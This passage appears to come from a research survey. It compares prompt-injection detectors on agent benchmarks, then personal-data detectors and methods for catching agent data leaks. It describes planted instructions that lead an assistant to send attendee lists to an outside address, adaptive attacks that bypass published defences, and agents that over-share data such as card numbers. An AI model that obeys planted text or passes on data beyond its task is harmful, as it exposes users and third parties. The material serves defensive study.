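Structured text can trigger a detector even when it contains no instructions. The README files (introductory pages of software projects) that PIGuard flags are full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed this markup, PIGuard's false-positive rate on READMEs fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Removing the YAML field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many injections.

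Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labelled "other" and 4.4% when they were labelled "tool_result". Operators can make changes like this for free.

However, they do not make a detector effective if it is unsuited to the input. Without the YAML field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Removing markup lowers the scores of many harmless outputs, but a few still score as high as the attacks, and those few determine the threshold.

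### The attacks that nearly all detectors miss

All the attacks in AgentDojo try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. The attacks in BIPIA have a wider range of goals. They include what Liu calls task-irrelevant injections, where the planted text asks the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. Meta's older Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the other detectors caught more than 20%.

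Missing an injected request for an unrelated, harmless task may not hurt the user much. Other misses are more worrying, and they differ between detectors. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that distort the answer to the user's own question, while the Qwen judge caught almost none of them. But in one group of attacks on programming answers, the judge caught 61% and Sheltron caught 16%.

Giving a detector the user's request does not always help. Sheltron can take the request as an extra input, although its developers don't document this use. When Liu added the request on AgentDojo, Sheltron's AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, it began flagging 69.7% of harmless outputs. Sheltron was probably never trained on inputs in this form.

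### Testing on datasets left out of training

Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, found a similar problem in activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, with about 105,000 examples. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, as is usual, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996.

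Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912, and on three other models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The results for a single dataset could also depend heavily on the underlying model. With InjecAgent left out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

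One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A probe can then label an example correctly by recognising its dataset, without detecting an attack. For example, if all the business emails in the training data are harmless, the probe can learn to treat email formatting as a sign that text is harmless. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify which dataset an example came from was right 96.6% of the time.

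To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into a larger set of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A probe gives every feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn and compared the new weight, w_j^(−i), with the original:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r_j was below 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

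Removing the Llama shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular features cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets in training, did not close the gap either.

Hashmi and colleagues saw the same weakness in their much simpler word-based classifier. It reached an F1 score of 0.738 on BIPIA when trained on other BIPIA examples, but only 0.453 when trained on a different collection of email attacks.

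### Does a detection rate of 7% to 37% mean that detectors fail?

Fomin also tested existing detectors on indirect injections in emails, tables and code. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, Meta's Llama Guard caught 27.4%, and a Llama-3.1-8B judge caught 7.1%. In the abstract, Fomin describes all three as failing on indirect attacks against agents.

Some of these three figures are more informative than others. Llama Guard is a conversation safety filter that does best on openly harmful requests, so its low score here is unsurprising. The judge was prompted only to classify inputs as safe or unsafe, and its score depends mostly on the prompt. In a separate comparison of four prompts, Fomin found that detection ranged from 11% to 93%. With the 93% prompt, which gave the model the role of a security analyst, the judge also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. With three worked examples in the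 prompt, it caught 46.0% of injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, which may be the fairest single figure for this judge. Liu's judges were given a more specific question and tested on different attacks, so their higher scores on agent benchmarks don't contradict these results.

Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Fomin's own probe caught 66.7%, but with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate, the probe caught only 20.5%.

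Fomin reports no Prompt Guard 2 result for attacks inside tool responses, because the model's input format has no place for tool descriptions. Liu gave the model only the text of each output, which avoided this problem.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

NotInject is a set of harmless texts that tests whether detectors raise false alarms over words common in attacks. To build it, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, searched for words that are far more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, and had a language model and three people remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. ProtectAI v2 flagged a typical example, a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code, because it gave too much weight to "ignore".

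In 2024, Meta's first Prompt Guard correctly passed only 0.9% of the harmless texts in NotInject, while ProtectAI v2 passed 56.6% and InjecGuard passed 87.3%. Newer models did much better in tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), where two raised no false alarms on NotInject. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

But these newer models are general safety filters, which can pass NotInject because they do not detect injections. In the 2024 tests, Llama Guard 3 passed 99.7% of NotInject but caught only 28% of the attacks.

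A good NotInject score also doesn't guarantee few false alarms on tool outputs. InjecGuard, which gives the same scores as PIGuard, flagged about 13% of NotInject but 29.5% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo. Its developers trained it to ignore trigger words, but that does not help much if it is reacting to YAML formatting.

### The best detector depends on the setting

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a study from May 2026, trained several types of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them in three new settings. A different type came first in each, judged by an F1 score averaged over harmful and harmless texts:

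- DeBERTa, a small language model, was best at separating openly harmful requests from ordinary instructions (0.75).
- A simple count of words and word pairs was best at separating injections from NotInject's harmless texts (0.81).
- A classifier based on meaning, combined with handwritten rules, was best on a larger set of typical injections (0.73).

The ranking also depends on the measure. In the NotInject setting, DeBERTa caught 35% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23% for the word count. Both figures varied widely across three random splits of the training data, so this reversal is uncertain.

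The effect of the setting is clearer for ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda used without retraining. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 33% of the typical injections, more than any detector they had trained, but only 0.3% in the NotInject setting. None of the three settings uses tool outputs, and the first isn't about injection, so the study is better evidence that detector rankings change with the setting than of which detector an agent needs.

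### Attackers who adapt, and simulated tools

All of these detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

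A cleverer attacker would not change the false-alarm results. PIGuard flags "Password updated." whether or not anyone is attacking, so it would stop the same share of harmless tasks.

Those results depend on how realistic the tool outputs are. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from invented databases, whereas real agents also read web pages, long documents and raw responses from other software. Since formatting alone can change a false-positive rate severalfold, the exact percentages will differ in deployment. Replaying only the correct calls also leaves out the error messages and irrelevant search results that an agent reads after making a wrong call.

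Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and placing them in product reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors. The comparison also leaves out closed commercial detectors. Liu expects the results that held on both agent benchmarks to carry over to real agents. On both, the same detectors flagged too many harmless outputs, and Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, which were built for agents, performed best.

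## How is personal data detected in text?

A personal-data detector usually has to mark exactly where each name, phone number or address begins and ends, whereas an injection detector can flag a whole tool output. Researchers call each marked stretch of text a span. Other software can then mask the spans or hold the message back. The methods below find personal data but do not determine whether the recipient should have it.

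### Patterns and checksums

The oldest method uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a text, such as "14 to 19 digits, with or without spaces". PDF Tools' *pattern recognizers*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes a typical process. The software finds every match, checks its format, tests its checksum, raises the score if certain words appear nearby, and outputs the match with its score. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, combines the same elements.

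A checksum is a calculation built into a number to expose typing errors. Card numbers use the Luhn check. It works like this for 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Six 5s become 10 and two 4s become 8.
2. Where doubling gives two digits, add them together, so each 10 becomes 1. The doubled digits now contribute 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 = 22.
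3. Add the eight remaining digits, which come to 6 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 38.
4. The total is 60. It is divisible by 10, so the number passes.

If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. The check rejects about 90% of random digit strings, but a long list of order numbers will still contain some that pass. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a rule in its data-protection products, therefore also looks for supporting evidence within 300 characters of the number before it reports high confidence. The rule skips reserved test numbers, so it should ignore the example number. International bank account numbers have a stricter checksum, which only about one in 97 random numbers passes.

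Names have no checksum and no fixed shape, so this method can't find them.

### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations from their context. Presidio uses one to detect names and places, and uses patterns to detect most other types of personal data.

Automated detection of personal data can be sensitive to small details such as capitalization and punctuation. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 tutoring chats that a platform had redacted with Presidio and found 159 names the tool had missed. In examples they built to reproduce the failures, Presidio detected the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not without the comma.

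Most recognisers have a fixed set of labels. GLiNER, a family of small open models, takes the labels as input along with the text, so an operator can add "employee badge number" without retraining the model. The model returns each span whose score for a label is above a threshold. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a version trained to detect personal data with 42 labels, using only 4,910 synthetic texts. Its spans can overlap, so if a web address contains an access token, the system can mask the token and leave the rest of the address readable.

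### How Privacy Filter turns words into spans

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop. It is a token classifier, which means that it assigns a label to every token in the text. The model card from OpenAI (2026) describes three steps:

1. The model reads the text in a single pass. In each of its layers, a token can draw on up to 128 tokens on either side, whereas a chatbot's model uses only earlier ones.
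2. It gives each token a probability for each of 33 classes. There are eight labels: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each label comes with four tags, for the beginning (B), inside (I) or end (E) of a span, or for a span of a single token (S). The remaining class is background (O), for text that is not personal data.
3. A decoder chooses the most probable sequence of tags that forms valid spans. This is the constrained Viterbi step.

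Take the sentence "Email Ben Morgan today", with one token per word. These probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out every label except the one for people:

| | O | B | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Morgan | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| today | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Picking the highest number in each row gives O, S, E, O. That is a complete one-word name followed by the end of a name that never began. The decoder rules this out, because an end tag has to follow a beginning or inside tag with the same label. It compares valid sequences by multiplying their probabilities:

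- O, B, E, O: 0.97 × 0.44 × 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 0.33
- O, S, S, O: 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.97 ≈ 0.05
- O, S, O, O: 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.06 × 0.97 ≈ 0.03

The system chooses the first sequence, so it masks "Ben Morgan" as one name. With all 33 classes, four tokens have about 1.2 million possible sequences. The Viterbi algorithm avoids listing them all by moving from left to right and keeping only the best path to each tag at each token.

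The real decoder also adds adjustable terms for moving between tags. For instance, an operator can penalise long stretches of background, which makes the system mask more borderline words. This raises the detection rate, usually called recall in this field, and lowers precision.

### The gap between 96% and 54%

OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 96%.

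Some of the apparent false alarms were errors in the benchmark. OpenAI had a reasoning model review spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. The model judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data, and people who checked 100 of these decisions agreed with all of them. After this correction, precision was 96.79%, recall 98.08% and F1 97.43%. The review can't find names that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter missed, so the true recall may be a little lower.

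SPY, a set of legal questions and medical consultations with synthetic personal data, was much harder. Privacy Filter's F1 score on it was only 54%. Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training data raised the score to 88%, and fine-tuning on 10% raised it to 96%.

Before fine-tuning, precision on SPY was 41% and recall 80%. A deployment with similar text that skipped this step would miss a fifth of the personal data, and about six in ten of the tokens it masked would be harmless. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what to mask. SPY counts only information about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name counts as an error, although many operators would want it masked. OpenAI also attributes the gap to unusual kinds of account number, which is a more ordinary failure.

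How well Privacy Filter performs for an operator depends on how closely the operator's text and definition of personal data match the ones it learned, so the operator can't predict performance from the 96% or 54% figure. The practical way to find out is to label a sample of real traffic and test the filter on it.

A few hundred labelled examples may also be enough to train an alternative. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller multilingual model. It outperformed the unmodified Privacy Filter after training on about 500 synthetic English examples, or on 100 customer-support messages in French, German or Spanish. However, the comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted any overlap with the correct span from it but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter.

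### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same task when given a prompt that lists the kinds of data to find. It returns the matching strings, and ordinary software then locates them in the text.

Judges are particularly good at avoiding false alarms that depend on context. On the tutoring chats, Presidio flagged 3,386 harmless expressions as dates, many of them fractions and other arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 16 when the prompt indicated which messages were about maths. Its precision was 89%, compared with Presidio's 25%, and both had recall of roughly 75%. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to help create the correct labels, which may have favoured the judges somewhat.

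*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 score (0.64), followed by GPT-4.1 (0.60), Privacy Filter (0.51), GLiNER (0.32) and Presidio (0.20). Sonnet found 84% of shortened mentions, such as "J. Smith", and Presidio found 2%. Sonnet also found 77% of a group of especially sensitive facts, such as religion, health and criminal record, while Presidio found 7%. These facts have no typical format, and Privacy Filter has no label for them. In a sentence about a colleague's illness, it may therefore mask the colleague's name but not the diagnosis.

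Judges cost more to run, and an operator who rents one has to send it the data that needs protecting. Judges may also follow instructions in the text they are checking. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude without exposing private details. They simulated users who asked the chatbot to rephrase a text but keep one odd-looking word, a person's unusual name, intact. This harmless request raised the share of summaries that contained the name from 3.9% to 18.2%. The request made no difference for common first names.

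### Four kinds of filter on reasoning traces

An agent's written reasoning can repeat personal data from its prompt, and the operator may store that reasoning in logs. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) tested six models by giving them fictional personal data of eleven types and then asking for it back. The models were supposed not to repeat the data, but on average they repeated it in 52% of cases when asked directly and in 86% when asked to reason step by step.

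The team then tried several filters on the outputs:

- A set of rules matched formats such as a social security number.
- A simple classifier weighed the words in the text, after training on 2,220 examples.
- GLiNER2, a small entity recogniser, searched for labels such as "full name".
- Language-model judges, o4-mini and Claude Opus, decided whether an output contained a leak.

To reflect how much harm a leak could do, the main score weights each type of data:

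risk-weighted F1 = Σ (w_k × F1_k) / Σ w_k

F1_k is the score for data of type k. The weight w_k is 1 for four mild types, including names and job titles; 3 for five medium types, such as phone numbers and personal email addresses; and 9 for credit card and social security numbers.

| | Recall | Unweighted F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Word classifier | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
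| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini judge | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus judge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

No method was best for every model. The Opus judge was best on the outputs of Llama, Mixtral and Qwen3, with scores above 0.96. On DeepSeek-R1 it scored only 0.26, and the plain rules were best with 0.64. GLiNER2 was best on the other two models and never scored below 0.62. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 rewords the data in its long reasoning in ways that filters miss.

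GLiNER2's lead in the last column depends heavily on the weights. They add up to 37, with 18 for the two high-risk types and 1 for names, so a filter could miss every name and lose less than 3% of the maximum score. The unweighted score would be a better guide in the calendar example, where the data at risk is a list of attendees, and by that measure the Opus judge is clearly ahead. The confidence intervals for the two risk-weighted scores also overlap widely, since the average covers only six models.

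### Harmless text that detectors mask

OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter contains an apparently unintentional example of overmasking. In a sample email about a product launch, the filter masks the launch date as a private date and a project file number as an account number. Under the model card's definitions, a private date must identify a private person, which a launch date does not. If the filter did this to the calendar record, the assistant might be unable to move the meeting.

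Numbers cause many such errors. In the tutoring chats, Presidio masked part of the answer to 9351 / 7 as a driver's licence number, and over 99% of its driver's-licence redactions were wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiNER2-PII confuses product names with people's names, and its precision on SPY was only about 35%.

Public figures are harder to handle because their names are real personal names. Privacy Filter's label is meant for private people, but OpenAI warns that it may mask public entities when the context is ambiguous, so a news summary could lose the name of a head of government. OpenAI has tuned an internal version to distinguish public from private information, such as an official state residence from a private address.

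### Names, languages and formats that detectors miss

Pham and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short texts where each could refer to either a person or a thing, and tested twelve language models. GPT-5-mini, one of the best, detected 99.6% of common American first names and 98% of names resembling places, but only 65% of those resembling organisations and 58% of those resembling minerals. The larger GPT-5 detected 12% of the mineral-like names.

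These texts are ambiguous by design, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of the hardest names. The rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to everyday performance, but they still suggest that people with rare names get less protection.

For other languages, the published measurements conflict. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic text, Privacy Filter's F1 score was 93% for Portuguese, 90% for Russian, 88% for Arabic and 76% for Hausa. Uppala measured 3% for Ukrainian and 4% for Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and concluded that operators should avoid the filter for non-Latin scripts. But even English scored only 40% in Uppala's test, and Portuguese 7%, so the script is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test used a general collection of names in encyclopaedia-style text. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom Privacy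 Filter is supposed to leave alone, so the 3% is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a Ukrainian customer's email.

Identifiers are also easier to miss when the surrounding text doesn't indicate what they are. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", and 32% of those that stood alone. Unusual formatting has a similar effect, with recall of 67% for numbers written out as words and 63% for identifiers with extra spaces. When line breaks split a web address that contained someone's name, the filter labelled two of the pieces as people and missed the rest.

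Some personal data falls outside a detector's labels, and a single average detection rate would hide this gap. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that, on Dutch hospital notes, OpenAI's detector found 97.4% of patients' names and 77.7% of ages and birthdates, but only 12.6% of healthcare organisations and none of the 31 mentions of a profession.

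### Counting spans, characters or documents

Suppose a text contains the name "Ben Morgan" and a detector masks only "Ben". This is a miss if the detected span must match the name exactly, but a success if any overlap is enough. If scoring is by character, the detector found three of the nine letters. The document still contains part of the name, so it would fail a test that requires the whole name to be removed.

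How matches are counted can change which detector looks better. Vats and colleagues counted any overlap with the right type as a success in their main comparison. When they required exact boundaries, Privacy Filter's F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.17, below GLiNER's 0.29, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Scores on SPY also vary with the counting method. OpenAI's 54% is a score for tokens. For the same unmodified model, Uppala measured about 46% by counting spans, and Zaratiana and colleagues, who required both the exact span and the right type on a smaller sample, measured about 37%.

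Counting by character can also give a lower recall than counting by span. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports a recall of 99.73% by span but 97.87% by character for one system on clinical text. The missed identifiers may have been longer than average, or the system may have covered some spans only partly. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation on Greek clinical text, is stricter about partial coverage and counts an identifier as removed only if no part of it survives.

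Detectors score by far the worst when results are counted per document, because a single missed mention fails the whole document. If a detector has a 98% chance of finding each mention of a name, and a report contains 50 mentions, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that misses are independent. In practice, a detector that misses a rare name once will probably miss it again, so the misses would be concentrated in fewer documents.

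*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies this count to 1,067 real police reports. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of them and Privacy Filter in 66.6%. GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool that runs on a general language model, did so in 22.8% with GPT-5.4. The researchers' own system, built on GPT-4.1 with prompts written for police reports, did so in 2.1%, though they had refined those prompts using errors from the same reports. The count includes every person's name, so some of Privacy Filter's misses may be names it treats as public.

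The most useful count depends on what the system does after a detection. Suppose the assistant is about to email the list of ten attendees, and the detector again has an independent 80% chance of finding each name. If the system holds the message when the detector finds at least one name, it will miss the list about once in ten million times. If the system instead masks the names it detects and sends the message, it will mask all ten only about 11% of the time.

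## How can a detector tell a leak from legitimate sharing?

An assistant that books a doctor's appointment has to send the clinic a name, a date of birth and perhaps a symptom. Blocking every message that contains personal data would make the booking impossible, so a detector has to judge who will receive the data and why.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on this problem uses contextual integrity, a theory that the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but wouldn't expect a bank's loan officer to see.

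The theory describes every flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it concerns), its type and the terms of sharing. The table applies all five to two versions of the design review. In one, the assistant obeys the planted sentence. In the other, the user has asked it to send the attendee list to the building's reception desk.

| | Planted instruction | Harmless variant |
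|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's assistant | The user's assistant |
| Recipient | An unknown outside address | The reception desk |
| Subject | The ten attendees | The ten attendees |
| Type | Names and work email addresses | Names and work email addresses |
| Terms of sharing | None that the user or the attendees agreed to | The user asked for it, so that reception can let people in |

A detector that reads only the list of shared data gets the same input whether the sharing is legitimate or a leak. The recipient is usually easy to add because it is part of the tool call, but the detector has to infer the terms of sharing from the user's request and the surrounding records.

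People would sometimes disagree about the terms, for example if the assistant sent the list to a caterer without being asked. Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. For *AgentCIScope* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues had a language model judge each item from the viewpoint of a strict, a moderate and a relaxed person, and kept only the items where all three found the disclosure wrong. Scores on a benchmark like this are weak evidence of how a detector handles borderline cases.

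### Judges that know the recipient

A detector can hold each outgoing message while a language model judges it in context. In *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026), the system records the message, its destination, the user's instruction, the task, and whether the user or the agent wrote the request.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, tested a judge of this kind that works in three steps:

1. After the agent reads emails or other records, a model lists the pieces of information in them and fills in the five parts of contextual integrity for each.
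2. Before the agent sends or publishes anything, a second model call compares the outgoing text with this list.
3. For each piece of information, the judge lets it through, replaces it with something vaguer, or blocks it.

The test had 389 office tasks with invented data in working email, chat and calendar software. Five models ran the agent, and GPT-5.4 was always the judge. Wang and Zhang kept the three steps the same and changed only the question the judge answered.

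| Defence | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| A privacy instruction in the agent's own prompt | 43.0% |
| Judge: is this personal data about someone other than the user? | 26.5% |
| Judge: is this necessary for the task? | 19.7% |
| Judge: is it appropriate to share this with this recipient for this purpose? | 17.8% |

The question about context did best, but only slightly better than the question about necessity. The three questions achieved little without a separate judge. When Wang and Zhang put them in the agent's prompt as instructions instead, the leak rate was still about 41% on average.

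Most of the remaining leaks involve information that never reached the judge, because the first step missed 29.5% of the protected facts the agent read. The agents' average helpfulness hardly changed, but in one task the judge made a message so vague that it no longer answered anything. The study reports no false-positive rate. Language models did all the scoring, and their scores agreed least on the question about context.

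Leaks by inference are harder to catch because the message doesn't contain the secret. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agenda that mentioned deviations from a procedure and "remediation actions". A manager who was the target of a confidential audit could work out from this that the audit was under way.

PrivacyFlow tries to prevent such leaks before the agent acts. A model lists what each recipient would receive and what they probably know already, then simulates what they could conclude from both. The system can approve the plan, revise it, block it or ask the user. Across six models, PrivacyFlow reduced the share of steps with a leak by 53% to 80%. It still missed some inferences, as when the agent wrote "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money and could look up the patient's records.

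The extra reasoning also causes new failures. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow removed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it made 240 previously successful tasks fail and only 73 previously failed tasks succeed. Each sequence of tasks took 3.9 times as long. With GPT-5.4, the system consulted the user on 89% of steps, which few users would tolerate.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, also known as taint tracking, labels data at its source and keeps the label attached as the data moves. The calendar record might have the label "attendees only". Anything the agent writes after reading the record inherits that label, and ordinary code checks the label against the recipient before a message is sent. *SPA* (2026) describes FIDES, a system that merges the labels of everything the agent has read into one label recording how confidential and how trustworthy the material is.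 FIDES then checks every tool call against both properties.

Since the label doesn't depend on the wording, it also covers summaries and translations. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so once the assistant has opened the calendar record, even a note to the caterer that contains only "Friday at three" gets the label "attendees only". After a few more records, every message has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one message from another, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Some systems reduce it by replacing data with variables that the software can track separately, but Kim and colleagues warn that this slows the agent down considerably.

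*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines labels with a judge. Each private record's label lists the people who may receive it. Code outside the agent's influence identifies where a message is going and which records may have shaped it. The judge then receives those records in full alongside the message, so it can detect a paraphrase that a filter without the originals would miss. This method depends on accurate recipient lists, which somebody has to write or derive from existing access settings.

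### Rules on destinations

A simpler system uses fixed rules about which data may go where, and for what purpose. For example, a postal address may go to a delivery service but not into a product-support request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces such rules just before a tool call runs. It searches the call's arguments for protected values and blocks the call if the purpose, destination or field is not allowed.

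The monitor also detects derived values that the operator has registered in advance. For example, if the system converts an income of $175,000 into the customer tier "premium", the monitor can block a marketing call that contains "premium" even though the income itself is absent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases and unregistered calculations. It could also raise false alarms, since "premium" is an ordinary word in marketing. In a small local check, the monitor stopped all 21 forbidden calls and let through all three permitted ones. This confirms that the code works, but it is little evidence of how the monitor would perform with real agents.

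### Planted marker strings

A marker string, also called a canary or honeytoken, is a unique fake value that nobody has a reason to send. An operator could add an invented attendee with a random email address to the calendar record. If that address appears in an outgoing message, the agent has copied the attendee list.

Markers work well for passwords. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the real credentials stay in a separate store that only the tool software uses, and the model's context contains fakes. The agent never needs to write out a fake to do its work, so a fake in its output is strong evidence of a leak. A marker in the attendee list is less conclusive because the harmless email to reception would contain it too.

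Markers rarely raise a false alarm otherwise, but they miss nearly everything that the agent rewords. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled excerpts from agent runs:

| Method | Leaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns for formatted identifiers | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |

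In 184 of the 226 leaks classified by type, the agent had rephrased the information, for instance by writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. Marks hidden in a document's formatting are even more fragile. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that copying and pasting the text usually destroys them.

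A random marker would probably survive translation because it contains nothing to translate. A diagnosis stored in English, however, won't match its Spanish translation. A judge may recognise the translation, but El Yagoubi and colleagues set their judge's threshold on English text only and warn that other languages may need a different one.

### AgentRaft and data over-exposure

Agents also leak data without any attacker, simply by passing on more than the task needs. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure. In their example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent forwards the card number as well. They define the over-exposed data as

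D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is the part of it that reached a third party. D_int is what the user meant to share. D_nec is what the user didn't mention but the task requires. The backslash means "except for". Here D_trans contains the date, the amount and the card number, D_int contains the date and the amount, and D_nec is empty, so the card number is over-exposed.

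AgentRaft searches for such cases in five steps:

1. The software works out which tools can pass data to which others. It compares their input and output types, and a language model then discards combinations that make no sense.
2. It finds every path from a tool that reads the user's data to a tool that sends data to a third party.
3. For each path, it chooses which fields of a record the user wants to share, and a language model writes five realistic requests that should lead the agent along that path.
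4. The agent carries out the requests in a test environment. The software labels the fields that the user did not want to share and records the data at the source, at each tool in between and at the destination. A language model looks for the labelled fields in the outgoing data, including reworded or combined versions.
5. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judge whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without sending the field. The majority decides.

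Lin and colleagues built four test agents with tools modelled on popular real ones and tested 474 paths. AgentRaft flagged over-exposure on 319 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 295, a precision of 92.5%.

Voting made detection clearly more accurate. In the office scenario, each model on its own missed between 16 and 22 of 168 over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged between 8 and 22 of 95 necessary ones. Voting together, the three models missed three and wrongly flagged four. Three models whose mistakes were unrelated would do about this well, so these models apparently make few of the same mistakes. For 150 requests, voting nearly tripled token use but added only 9% to the running time.

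How much AgentRaft misses overall is unknown. With 150 requests, it found 75 of 76 affected paths that it had itself identified earlier, while randomly written requests found at most nine. This result measures how efficiently AgentRaft finds those paths again.

Lin and colleagues also tested five existing agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 2,337 paths that the agents followed at least once, 759 (32.5%) had over-exposure in at least one attempt. The share of requests with over-exposure ranged from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Since the agents shared a model, the difference must come largely from the software around it. Their rates could be quite different with the models they normally use.

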